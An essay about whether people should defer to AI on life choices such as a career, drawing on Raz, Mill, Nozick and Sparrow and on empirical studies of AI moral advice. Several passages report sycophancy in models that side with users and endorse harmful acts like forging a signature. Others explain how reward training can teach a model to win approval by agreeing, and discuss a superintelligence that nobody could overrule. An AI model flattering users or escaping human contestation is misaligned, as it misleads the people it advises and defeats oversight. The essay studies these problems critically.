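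Robert Wolff held that authority and moral autonomy are incompatible. *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism* (Gur, 2024) contrasts his view with Raz's. Raz answered, in a passage Kirby quotes, that autonomy doesn't require people to decide every issue on its merits. Delegating can therefore be a way of exercising autonomy, as when Ana uses her own judgement to choose a tax adviser and then doesn't have to judge every allowance herself.

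But her judgement about whom to trust has to be sound. Raz says that an authority's legitimacy must be knowable to the people under it, so an AI that would choose better has no authority over Ana if she can't tell it from one that only claims it would. Kirby argues that Raz can't combine this requirement with his view of government, which allows a state to act on true beliefs about the good life that some citizens don't share. Without the requirement, a system could have authority over Ana even if she had no grounds for believing that it did.

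### Which choices are Ana's to get wrong?

Raz's exception to Premise 4 is the condition about Ana deciding for herself. Kirby explains that Raz describes autonomous people as "part creators of their own moral world" because they partly determine what is valuable for them by taking up projects, causes and relationships. Ana can therefore have a reason to decide for herself even when she would otherwise act on her reasons better by following someone else.

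Kozlovski denies that the exception covers a decision just because it is important or personal. People already let software trade stocks and drive cars, so high stakes don't rule out delegation. And if there were a correct answer about which job is ideal for someone, he thinks it would be absurd to ignore it just because the decision is personal. But this assumes that the person cares only about getting the correct answer, which Raz denies.

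A better test is to ask what Ana would lose if someone else got the answer right for her. She would lose nothing if the choice were the dose of a medicine or a pension fund, and probably nothing if it were between two similar flats. But suppose her husband learned that she had found the case for marrying him unconvincing and had gone ahead because a system told her to. He would have a complaint even if the marriage was happy, because he wanted her to choose him. Part of the value of religion, friendship and having children also comes from choosing them oneself.

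Her career lies somewhere in between. If she wanted a nursing job mainly to pay the rent, she would lose little by letting a system pick the hospital, but she would lose much more by letting it decide whether she stays if that choice is how she decides what kind of daughter to be. One decision can also contain both kinds of question. Whether to go abroad may be hers to decide, but few people care about choosing the type of visa themselves.

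The size of the difference matters too. Ana might reasonably prefer her own choice of job to a slightly better one that a system would have picked, but it would be strange to ignore a warning that the laboratory is about to go bankrupt for the sake of independence. And if neither job is better, then on Raz's account the system has no authority, because her reasons don't favour either job and following the system can't help her act on them better.

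### Is choosing part of living well?

According to Noema's *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI*, European moral thinkers mostly asked whom people must obey until Immanuel Kant invented the modern idea of autonomy. In his essay *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), Kant complains about people who have a book to understand things for them, a pastor to be their conscience and a doctor to decide what they eat. He calls this immaturity and blames it on laziness and cowardice when people are capable of thinking for themselves.

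The doctor is an odd item on that list, because ignoring good medical advice isn't obviously more mature than taking it. Kant's complaint is strongest against people who could think about something and don't bother, and weaker against someone who has thought hard and concluded that another judge is better. He also held that an officer on duty should obey orders but be free to criticise them in print, so he didn't think people must always act on their own conclusions.

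In the third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that a person who lets the world choose his plan of life needs only an ape's ability to imitate. Someone who chooses for himself has to observe, foresee, judge and then stick to the decision, and Mill thinks these abilities grow only with use, as muscles do. He grants that a person might be guided along a good path without any of this, but asks what such a person would be worth as a human being. He also imagines automatons in human form that build houses, fight battles, try legal cases and even say prayers. He thinks it would be a considerable loss to replace even the people of his own day with them, though he considered those people poor specimens.

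Mill also argues, in his next chapter, that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. An AI that really chose better would defeat that argument. His argument that choosing develops our abilities would still hold, but it only shows that people need practice, and Ana can practise on other choices while a system looks after her pension. Researchers can measure how much relying on AI weakens people's judgement. Mill's remaining claim is that what people are matters as well as what they get done. Better results from a machine can't refute that, but a reader who doesn't already believe it may not find his example of the automatons convincing.

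Robert Nozick offers a sharper test in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He starts with his famous experience machine, which would give people the experiences of any life they liked while they floated in a tank. He thinks we wouldn't plug in, partly because we want to do things and not only feel as if we had done them. He then adds a result machine, which produces in the world any result its user would have produced. It would actually make Ana's discovery and make sure her parents had company. Nozick still finds this disturbing, because such a machine would be living our lives for us.

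But an AI that only picks Ana's job differs from the result machine, because she would still spend her days in the laboratory or on the ward. Similarly, many people have married partners whom a matchmaker found, and they still live their marriages themselves. Nozick's example is a strong reason not to let a machine live for us, but it is a reason not to let one choose for us only to the extent that choosing is part of living.

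Autonomy may also matter a great deal and still be outweighed by something else. Krook (2025) denies this in *When Autonomy Breaks*, claiming that no reward can adequately compensate for losing autonomy. His main example is the American slave owners who defended slavery by saying that slaves were happy. He is right that happiness would not have justified slavery. But slavery gave owners power over nearly everything a person did, so the example doesn't show that giving up a single choice is never worth it. Ana would surely let a machine pick her next job if that were the only way to save her father's life.

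Mill himself allowed that a passer-by may pull someone back from an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn them, since they don't want to fall into the river. If there was only a risk of falling, he thought the passer-by should warn them and let them decide. According to *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy*, Raz claims that autonomy is valuable only in pursuit of the good. On that view, a gambler's freedom to keep losing money has no value to him as autonomy. The chapter calls the claim too strong, but someone could agree and still think the gambler's house matters more than his freedom to gamble.

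These cases fall well short of supporting Premise 4, under which Ana should let a system choose her career even if it would choose only slightly better. Nobody would pull a person off a safe bridge because there is a slightly better one upstream, and Ana's case is similar.

### "What makes you boss?"

Ana's brother may know better than she does how to invest her savings, but that doesn't entitle him to log in and move them. The political philosopher David Estlund calls inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan about whether economists should have more power over policy, he asked, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Estlund argued that "I'm right about what the law should be" doesn't entail "I should rule" without some further premise. He thought economists' expertise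 couldn't justify authority over everybody, because reasonable citizens could doubt that economists know best.

In *On Bosses* (2006), written for Cato Unbound, Estlund said that there can be legitimate bosses, but that "because I know best" isn't what makes them legitimate. His own test was whether the claim to expertise is generally acceptable, leaving aside crazy people. Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that knowing best seems a far better answer than "because there are more of us", the answer a majority can give. He also suspected that Estlund's test came close to assuming democracy in order to defend it.

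The objection has force against an AI that governs a society. People can reasonably distrust such a system, especially if most of the evidence for its wisdom comes from the company that built it. *Authority and Expertise* also raises a practical difficulty. An expert's directives are useful only if people can identify and follow them more reliably than they can act on the underlying reasons, and citizens with different outlooks may have reason to follow different experts. A devout farmer and an atheist economist, for example, might each have good grounds for trusting a different AI. Estlund's test doesn't exclude AI permanently, though, because distrust that is reasonable now could become unreasonable after decades of good results that anyone could inspect.

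Another reply is that people can be too incompetent to hold power, even if competence doesn't entitle anyone to it. *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* reports that the philosopher Jason Brennan uses this kind of argument to deny the vote to uninformed and irrational people. But it depends on voters having power over other people. Ana isn't governing anyone when she picks her own job, so Brennan's argument gives no reason to take the choice from her.

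In her own life, Ana can easily answer Estlund's question by making the system boss, as people do when they freely give trustees and lawyers power to act for them. But Kirby explains that Raz thought this sort of consent can't generally justify an authority that doesn't already serve people well, although it can tip the balance in marginal cases. Ana's signature doesn't oblige her to obey a bad adviser. On matters that are hers to decide, a system would seem to need both skill and her agreement, since her brother's skill alone doesn't give him control of her savings.

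### A kind master

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that once computers got control, they might keep us as pets if we were lucky. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) argues that this would be a disaster even if the computers were kind. He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Power is arbitrary if nothing forces its holder to respect the other party's interests as that party sees them. The holder dominates even without using the power, as an owner does when he allows his dog the run of the house but could stop allowing it.

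Sparrow argues that a friendly AI that interfered only for our own good would be a benevolent dictator. He holds that we can be free under someone else's power only if we can contest their decisions and, as a last resort, remove them. He grants that AI can be a useful tool if it asks what we want and then carries it out. But people who worry about superintelligence usually assume that it could defeat any attempt to limit it, so we would still depend on its goodwill.

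Even if an AI's makers could guarantee that it would never want to harm us, Sparrow thinks we would still be unfree as long as it could harm us if it did want to. For us to be free, it would have to be incapable of wanting to, and he doubts that anyone could build that into a superintelligence. Making its motives permanent would also make permanent any mistakes it had made about our interests. People would have a strong incentive to please it, and Sparrow expects many women and many employees to recognise the position of having to guess what a powerful person wants.

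A defender can say that people already depend on those who know better, such as doctors, elders and matchmakers, without being slaves. This is true if Ana can leave her doctor for another or turn down a matchmaker's suggestions. It is less true if her elders would throw her out of the house for refusing the husband they chose, however wise their choice. These examples support delegation when people can refuse without serious consequences, and Sparrow's view when they can't.

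Sparrow's argument is about an AI that nobody could overrule, and being good at picking jobs doesn't give a system that power. The company that runs the system may come closer to Pettit's definition. It could alter the system overnight, changing the career advice that millions of people receive, and its customers could do little to contest the change. Sparrow concedes that in some circumstances people might be right to become AI's pets, but he sees that prospect as a threat.

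### Can a forecast replace a vote?

Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, suppose that AI does the central work of science more accurately, more quickly and with less bias than people do, and ask whether it should choose what science investigates. They grant, for the sake of argument, that it understands human values perfectly. They still think people should choose, because a community's members decide what they care about partly by deliberating, rather than by discovering values that are already fixed. That process of deliberation gives the decision its authority.

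Heidari and Mohseni compare this to an election. Even if an AI could predict the result with certainty, announcing the winner wouldn't replace the vote. That seems right about authority, because if a government cancelled an election and swore in the predicted winner, the losing side would have a grievance that it wouldn't have had after losing at the polls. Rondel (2012) argues in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* that Raz's account can't convincingly explain where democratic authority comes from. The cancelled election may show why, since only the count would give the winner authority to govern, even though following the forecast would serve everyone's existing reasons just as well.

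A family conversation is a better example of how values form than the election, since many voters know their choice before the campaign begins. Suppose Ana wants to go, her mother wants her at home, and her father has kept quiet. When they talk, he says he has always wanted to live somewhere warmer, and by the end of the evening all three want to look at flats near the laboratory. An AI might have predicted this, but if it had rented a flat without waiting for the conversation, it would have acted on a wish that none of them had yet.

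Real decisions are often much worse than this. Heidari and Mohseni admit that scientists and funders already choose most research questions with little input from the people affected, and that human judgement can be slow, biased or captured by narrow interests. Individuals, too, often choose under pressure or without knowing enough. Ana's professor wants her to go, the offer expires on Friday, and she has never lived abroad. In Kirby's summary, Raz holds that autonomy requires informed decisions, freedom from coercion and a range of worthwhile options. A person who has none of these loses less autonomy than it seems when someone else decides.

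Usually, though, poor deliberation is a reason to help people deliberate better. Heidari and Mohseni welcome AI that works out what the public prefers and proposes research agendas, as long as people set the standards for judging its proposals, can state their reasons for adopting them, and have real authority to reject them. They would let people delegate many routine choices, and they accept that speed may matter more than human understanding in an extreme emergency. In Ana's case, a system could relieve the pressure by drafting a polite request for another month, while leaving the choice to her.

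### Three arrangements for Ana

| | Who decides | What happens if Ana disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Advice she weighs | Ana | She does what she thinks best |
| A recommendation she has agreed to follow | Ana, in advance | She follows it anyway |
| A decision made for her | The system | Nothing changes |

None of the objections rules out advice, and Ana can take it without accepting Premise 4. If the system's reasons persuade her in the right cases, she will make the better choice more than 70 times in 100, gaining some of the other 20 while still deciding for herself. Advice gained her nothing in the earlier arithmetic because that covered only the case where the system never changed her mind.

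The risk is that Ana stops weighing the advice without noticing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* compares people who fail to govern themselves to a political leader who keeps the office but has no real power. Heidari and Mohseni describe a similar problem in science, where nobody can see whether a researcher chose a hypothesis or just accepted the one an AI ranked first. They suggest checking whether a named person can answer for the choice and really could have rejected it. Ana could try explaining to her mother, without her phone, why she is going abroad. If she can say only that the system recommended it, she has deferred to the system instead of weighing its advice.

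Agreeing to follow a recommendation makes sense when Ana has good grounds to distrust her own judgement. She may know that she gives in to guilt whenever her mother rings, so on Monday she promises herself that she will accept whichever job the system recommends on Friday. Raz defends this kind of delegation, and Ana herself has decided to delegate.

To benefit from the system's better judgement, however, Ana has to follow it even when she disagrees, and she also has to be able to stop if she is to avoid domination. If she stops whenever she disagrees, she is back to taking advice. She can ease this tension by keeping the right to withdraw but resolving to use it only on certain grounds. She could withdraw if her father had received a diagnosis on Thursday that the system didn't know about, or if the laboratory was paying the company for recruits, but not just because she disliked Friday's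 answer.

That resolution is easy to keep for a pension fund but harder for a job. If Ana's heart sinks when she reads the recommendation, she may have just learned how much she wanted the other job, or she may be having the attack of guilt she made the agreement to guard against. Often she won't be able to tell which, so such agreements are poorly suited to large personal choices.

How long the promise lasts also matters. Mill thought that nobody should be able to sell themselves into slavery, because the freedom to choose doesn't include the freedom to give up choosing altogether. A promise about one job is nothing like slavery, but a standing promise to follow a system on everything is a little closer. Taking the choice back may also become harder. Krook expects institutions to resist human decisions once machines make the important ones. If banks charged more for loans to people who had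 ignored a career recommendation, Ana could still refuse hers, but borrowing would cost her more.

The third arrangement doesn't require Ana's agreement. For example, a regional health service might assign her to the nursing job because its system forecasts that she will do better there. Krook compares this to a conservatorship, in which a guardian takes over decisions for someone who can't make them in their own interests. He imagines a well-meaning AI doing this to all of humanity, leaving people to either decide for themselves and get worse results or submit to the AI.

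The comparison counts against Premise 4. Courts appoint a conservator because a person can't look after their own interests, not because the conservator would do it better. If being better were enough, most of us would already have a conservator, because most of us know somebody wiser about money or love. When a patient is unconscious, someone else has to decide, and if an AI would choose better than the family, the family has a strong reason to listen to it. But Ana is conscious and well informed, even if she is taking a long time to make up her mind.

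## How could anyone check that an AI chooses better?

People can check a chess program's skill by seeing whether it wins. Someone who doubts Stockfish can play against it, and even a spectator who barely knows the rules can tell who won. Ana would like a similar test for a system whose makers say it is better than she is at choosing how to live. On Raz's account, the system has no authority over her without such a test, even if its makers are right.

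### Looking out of the window

The philosopher Sarah McGrath compares moral experts with weather forecasters. People who know nothing about meteorology can check a forecast of rain by looking out of the window, and after a year of checking they know which forecaster to trust. Nobody can test a moral expert against independent results. We can only compare the expert's verdict with our own opinions or other people's, which need checking just as much.

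Suppose Ana promised her mother six years ago that she would move home if her father ever fell ill. He now has a mild heart condition, and Ana asks the system whether the promise still binds her. Its answer is yes. She could test the system by comparing its answers to other questions about promises with her own, but that has the same flaw as marking a test against a panel's opinions, because a system with better answers than hers would score lower than one that copied her.

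Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of language models and found that the papers focus mainly on whether models match human judgements.

Ana could test the AI only on questions that almost everyone agrees on, such as whether it is wrong to poison a neighbour's dog for fun. That would expose a terrible adviser, but any adviser she was seriously considering would pass. She could also check the forecasts in its advice. If it tells her that her father will need daily help within three years, she will eventually find out whether it was right. A good record on such forecasts would give her reason to trust the next one, but it wouldn't be evidence about what she owes her mother.

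McGrath's point shows only that moral experts are hard to identify, not that none exist. Whether they exist is a separate dispute, and *Limitations of Computational Morality* notes that the case for AI as a cognitive enhancement assumes moral expertise is possible.

### Taking its word for it

Even if Ana had found a moral expert, philosophers would still disagree about whether she should take its word about the promise. Alison Hills argues against deferring to moral experts because deference doesn't give understanding. Ana would believe that the promise binds her without understanding why. She couldn't explain it to her brother, and she wouldn't know whether she would still be bound if her father recovered. If she kept the promise, she would do the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right.

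David Enoch defends moral deference because it can reduce the risk of doing wrong. If the adviser is more likely than Ana to be right about the promise, she raises the risk of wronging her mother by insisting on her own judgement. Her mother might reasonably care more about that risk than about how well Ana understands promising.

Both arguments seem partly right. Understanding is worth having, but when Ana has to answer the laboratory by Friday and a mistake would harm other people, it is hard to see why her understanding should come first. She can also defer now and try to understand later. The case for deferring is weaker when a choice mainly affects her own life, because she is less likely to wrong someone else.

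Enoch's argument also requires Ana to have some reason to think the adviser is more reliable than she is. She might get one from hindsight. Suppose each time she quarrelled with her brother, a friend told her at once that she was being unfair, and each time she agreed a month later. That is a kind of record, and she would be stubborn to ignore the friend the next time. But Ana herself judged whether the friend was right, and the friend may have talked her into agreeing.

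### One reason among others

Perhaps Ana has an option besides obeying the system or ignoring it. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) considers the view, which he calls AI Preemptionism, that a reliable system's output should replace the user's own reasons for believing something. This is Raz's view of directives applied to beliefs, and the same arithmetic supports it.

Lange rejects it. He worries that users will assume the system has already considered everything they know, when it hasn't. A system that also shapes what people read can make its own errors harder to notice. And an opaque system takes away the user's reasons without replacing them. The last worry applies more to software that reads X-rays than to a language model, which will give Ana as many reasons as she asks for, though she can't be sure that those reasons produced the answer.

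On Lange's alternative, the total-evidence account, the output counts as one reason among the user's others. The user should withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

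Otherwise the user defers, so in practice the account is closer to the view it replaces than its name suggests. If the system is well tested and nothing about the patient is unusual, a radiologist would follow the system on either view. But a radiologist who has to watch for the four exceptions must keep her skills up, which Lange counts as an advantage.

Lange is writing about factual expertise, and he thinks few current systems meet his requirements even there. Ana's question fails the first one, because nobody has validated any system on what daughters owe their parents. She could still give its answer some weight, but how much depends on how reliable it is. Suppose one job really is better, and before asking she thinks it three times as likely to be the nursing job. The system recommends going abroad. If it is right with probability $q$, and its errors are unrelated to hers, the odds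 become

$$\text{staying} : \text{going} = 3(1-q) : q$$

At $q = 0.7$ the odds that staying is better are 0.9 to 0.7, so she should still think it is. At $q = 0.8$ they are 0.6 to 0.8, so she should change her mind. Treating the advice as one reason among others is sensible, but she still has to estimate $q$, and McGrath's problem is that she has no independent way to do so.

### Whose advice do people prefer?

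Researchers who can't check directly whether advice is good can ask people to rate it. In a 2025 study, Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the New York Times column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 ethical dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, but the ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

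In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to using people who read quickly online as judges. He sees no reason to trust their average judgement over that of Appiah, who may have thought long and hard about an answer they find difficult to accept. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that Appiah was right, since we have no independent check on him either.

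In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) used better-qualified judges to compare Appiah with an earlier model, GPT-4, on 20 dilemmas. The judges included academics and clergy with experience in ethics, as well as business students and people recruited online. The dilemmas came from columns published after GPT-4's release, whereas GPT-4o may have seen some of the columns in Dillion's study during training. Meincke and colleagues also showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that it would write in his style.

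The raters found the two sources about equally useful. When they had to pick one, they chose the model's advice 57 per cent of the time. The ethics experts chose it 55.5 per cent of the time, but only 11 of them made such choices, too few to rule out no preference or a preference for Appiah.

Matching the style of human and AI answers is a sensible precaution when people are asked to compare them. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without knowing whether GPT-4 or a person had written them, and they rated GPT-4's higher. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes this result to the style of the writing.

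Knowing whether advice came from a human or an AI also affects how people judge it. In a second experiment by Meincke and colleagues, with 642 people, 72.6 per cent preferred a human adviser before they had seen any advice. When people read an answer from each, 53.2 per cent preferred the human's if the answers were labelled, and 46.3 per cent did if they were not. People's stated distrust of AI advice is therefore a poor guide to how they will rate it.

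Most of Ana's questions are closer to self-help than to newspaper ethics. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took 50 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. For each post they collected the comment with the most votes, another highly rated comment, and replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5. The 161 raters worked in fields such as teaching, counselling, personal training and human resources. They scored the responses without knowing who had written them, then ranked them by overall effectiveness and, separately, by how much they would help someone who followed them for several months.

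Both models beat both human comments, and their lead grew in the long-term ranking. This is impressive because the top comment had already won a vote among the forum's readers. But the raters only imagined someone following the advice for several months, and nobody in the study actually did so. A typical rater spent about 21 minutes on two posts and eight replies.

Two other results make it less clear what the ratings measure. Raters preferred GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5 on every quality except sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Either a generally more capable model gave worse advice, which would count against the view that wisdom improves along with test scores, or the ratings partly measure something other than the quality of advice. And when Kumar and colleagues had a model revise the top Reddit comments, the revised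 versions came first in a new overall ranking by 49 raters. They told the model to keep each comment's message and make only small edits, yet the average length rose from 113 words to 317. Raters may be partly rewarding thoroughness and polish.

### Advice that agrees with you

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a 2026 paper in *Science* by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, gives a stronger reason to doubt such ratings. The researchers first compared 11 leading models with people and found that the models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases. They also endorsed 47 per cent of a set of harmful actions, which included forging a supervisor's signature.

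HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) describes someone who left rubbish hanging from a branch at the entrance to a park with no bins, and asked whether this was wrong. The most popular reply on Reddit said the park had no bins because visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dilemma where the Reddit community had blamed the writer, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a model that the researchers had set up to either endorse or criticise their actions.

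| Effect of the agreeable replies | Imagined dilemmas | Real quarrels |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 43 to 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 21 to 28% lower | 10% lower |

People also rated the agreeable replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, trusted the source more and were more willing to go back to it. People who were told that a person had written the reply rated it more highly than those who thought it came from an AI, but it didn't influence their view of the dilemma any more. According to HealthDay, people called the agreeable and critical models objective equally often.

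The study's standard for who was in the wrong is mostly the opinion of Reddit users, a weakness McGrath would recognise. Cheng and colleagues got similar results with other judges, but those were people too. The experiment on real quarrels depends less on such judgments. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a model that always took their side or one that never did, whatever had happened. Unless nearly all the participants were in the right, the agreeable model must often have been wrong, and people still rated it higher on average.

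The study used models that are no longer the newest, and later ones may flatter less. It also had no neutral reply for comparison, so the results don't separate the effect of enjoying agreement from the effect of disliking criticism. Still, they show that people can rate advice highly because it is pleasant to hear.

This casts less doubt on the comparisons with Appiah and Reddit, where the raters read about someone else's problem and had nothing to gain from flattery. Ana, like the people with real quarrels, would be asking about her own problem. If she told the system that she was probably going abroad, and it replied that she was brave to put her own life first, she might well think the system was wise.

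### What happens when approval is the reward?

High ratings matter more when developers train on them. In a common method, people compare two replies to the same message and pick the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward function to these choices, giving each reply a score $r$ such that

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Developers train the model to produce replies with high scores. The scores are calculated with the Elo formula from chess, on a different scale. A reply gains points when someone prefers it to another reply, rather than by winning a game.

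Even a slight bias in the ratings can have a large effect. Suppose people prefer the agreeable reply 55 per cent of the time when two replies are otherwise equally good. Under the formula, the scores differ by only 0.2, but a model that always produced the higher-scoring reply would choose the agreeable one every time. Developers usually stop well short of this, because they also train for other things and limit how far training can move a model from its starting point. A system rewarded for approval still learns to win it, whether by giving better advice or by agreeing more.

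Cheng and colleagues think that training on ratings like their participants' probably contributed to the sycophancy they measured, but they haven't shown this, because they didn't train a model on those ratings. They also point out that companies have little incentive to correct sycophancy, because people come back to a model that agrees with them.

### Training for well-being

In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose a different reward, users' long-term well-being. They want companies to offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode trained on it. A user could ask it to act as a concierge who carries out requests, a collaborator who thinks with them, or a coach who challenges them. Three of the four researchers also worked on the Reddit comparison.

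Their example is a person who keeps asking a model whether someone's mixed signals mean romantic interest. "They're probably just busy" is comforting and may be true, so raters who see one exchange will like it. After weeks of such answers, the person may still not have faced the likelihood that the other person isn't interested. Raters who judge one reply at a time would not count this against the model.

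Anderson and colleagues suggest three ways to reward the model for how things turn out, each requiring more resources than the last. The first is to score each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as encouraging the user to see the other person's side. The second is to train another model to predict from part of a conversation how it will end. The third is to follow people over time and favor the conversations that leave them with less regret or more clarity.

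This would be better than asking people what they liked a moment ago. A coach who tells the gambler to stop will get poor ratings tonight and better ones next year. For a choice like Ana's, though, feedback is scarce and arrives late. She may move to another country only once in her life, and by the time she knows how it went, the company will have replaced the model several times.

Someone also has to decide what counts as well-being. Anderson and colleagues define it as how well a person's life goes over the longer term, not how they feel at the moment, and don't commit to one philosophical theory. They mention standard questionnaires, including the Satisfaction with Life Scale. They acknowledge that the techniques for passing a distant reward back to earlier replies don't determine what the reward should be, so someone has to specify it first.

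If the company specifies what counts as better, Ana gets the company's idea of a good life, and a company that profits from her subscription might not count it as an improvement if she needs the system less. If psychologists specify it with a questionnaire, they have to decide how much satisfaction, achievement and close relationships should each contribute, which is the question Ana began with. If Ana specifies it herself, the system can hold her to goals she has stated. This suits the gambler who wants to quit, but Ana has two goals that conflict. Her choice also affects the well-being of her parents, who aren't using the system.

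Low regret may not show that Ana chose well, although it seems to avoid the problem by letting people judge by their own standards. She might be glad of either job after ten years. A system rewarded for low regret could also succeed by making her feel better about whatever she chose, instead of helping her choose well. It might learn never to mention the laboratory again once she had turned it down.

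Anderson and colleagues answer the charge of paternalism by letting users choose the mode, see the reasons for any disagreement, and overrule the system. They admit that defaults and labels can still steer people, and want auditors to examine those too. This is a good answer to the worry that the system will push Ana around, but she still can't tell from it whether the system's advice is any good.

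### Checks that work a little

An optimist can reply that people choose doctors, friends and marriage counsellors without a perfect test, and that Ana can use several imperfect ones.

Ana can check whether the system is consistent. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, an early study of the chatbot, treats giving the same advice on the same issue as a minimum requirement for a reliable moral adviser. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers could change when only the labels on two options changed, from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Newer models may do better, and anyone can repeat the test. Ana could describe her choice twice, starting once with her parents and once with the laboratory. If the recommendation changed, she could tell, without knowing the right answer, that at least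 one recommendation was wrong or that the system had no real basis for preferring either option. But passing the test is weak evidence that a system chooses well, because one that always recommended the higher salary would also pass.

She can also examine its arguments. If one argument is that the promise binds her because her mother relied on it when she turned down a job in another city, Ana can find out whether that happened and think about whether it matters. Checking this would give her some of the understanding that Hills cares about. But she might mistake persuasive writing for good reasoning. Christian Terwiesch, who worked on the study with Meincke, told Scientific American that someone with the skill to persuade him could also persuade him that their ethical advice was good. Ana could guard against this by asking the system for the best case for each job. If both cases were equally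 convincing, she would learn that the system's persuasiveness is no evidence of which job is better.

Hindsight is a better check when she keeps the record herself. If she wrote down today what she hoped for and feared, she could compare the notes with her life in a year, before she had forgotten what she used to want. The notes would also make it harder for the system to talk her out of a regret.

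Finally, she could start with smaller decisions, as Bentham's Bulldog recommends for governments. For choices such as which evening class to take, she could toss a coin to decide whether to follow the system's choice or her own, and a month later record whether she was glad. If she would be glad of 70 per cent of her own choices and 90 per cent of the system's, she would need about 60 of each for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. At two decisions a week, that would take more than a year. Researchers could do it much faster, and detect smaller differences, by combining results from thousands of people.

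A good result would be evidence that the system can predict what Ana will be glad to have done with a free evening. How well the evidence applies to her larger choices depends on how similar they are to that one. Choosing between two flats is fairly similar. Deciding whether to keep her promise to her mother is much less similar, because she could be glad she broke it even if breaking it was wrong.

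## What has happened when people took life advice from AI?

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. In July 2025, the researchers had 2,302 British adults each pick one area of their lives (health, careers or relationships) and answer questions about it. They then assigned each person to one of nine versions of a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, and asked participants two to three weeks later what they had done since.

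In eight versions, GPT-4o discussed the person's problem. These combined three choices: whether its instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for concrete advice, and whether it could see what the person had said about themselves. In the ninth, the control, people talked with GPT-4o about a hobby or interest. They had also picked a problem area, so their results show how people fared without AI advice about it.

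### Did people follow the advice?

Of the people who discussed a problem, 75.6 per cent later said they had followed the advice. GPT-4o also gave advice in about four of every ten exchanges with the hobby group, and 59.5 per cent of that group said they had followed it. The gap of 16 percentage points between the groups is therefore more informative than the 75.6 per cent figure. People were also more likely to say they had followed the advice when they received more of it, which makes sense if they said yes after following just one suggestion.

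To see whether people were more careful when more was at stake, the researchers had a language model rate how consequential, time-consuming and hard to reverse the main piece of advice was. People still said they had followed more than 60 per cent of the advice it rated high or very high. Luettgau and colleagues found no clear relationship between the stakes and whether people followed the advice, and this worries them. However, most participants brought fairly minor problems, so we can't learn much from the trial about decisions as large as Ana's.

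These results are relevant to Premise 4 only as evidence of what people do, not of what they should do. They also don't show how many people deferred to GPT-4o, because people who found its reasons convincing would have answered yes too.

People might also have answered yes without having done much. The study relied on their own reports, and some may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Each person had only one conversation, with a version of GPT-4o from May 2024. The researchers also added a filter that blocked potentially harmful replies, which ordinary users don't have. About 0.09 per cent of the model's messages were potentially harmful, and without the filter 22 people would have seen one.

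### Did it make them better off?

The researchers combined ten measures, including mood, sleep, anxiety and social life, into one well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than those who had discussed a hobby, which isn't surprising after 20 minutes of talking about something like back pain or a difficult boss. Two to three weeks later, the difference had disappeared. At that follow-up, people whose version of GPT-4o had access to their personal details scored slightly higher than those whose version didn't, but no higher than the hobby group.

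After three weeks, the people who received GPT-4o's advice were no happier than those who dealt with their problems without it. This is evidence about the intermediate conclusion, that AI would choose better than people do, because advice much better than people's own judgement might have made them happier. But the right choice doesn't always make people happier, and three weeks is a short time. Someone who followed good advice to retrain as an electrician might be tired and poor by then.

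Within the advice groups, people who said they had followed the advice improved more than people who hadn't. The same was true in the hobby group, where the advice had nothing to do with anyone's problems, so the difference doesn't show that the advice worked. The researchers couldn't assign people at random to follow advice, and someone who is ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow it and to feel better.

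### What if the adviser were a coin?

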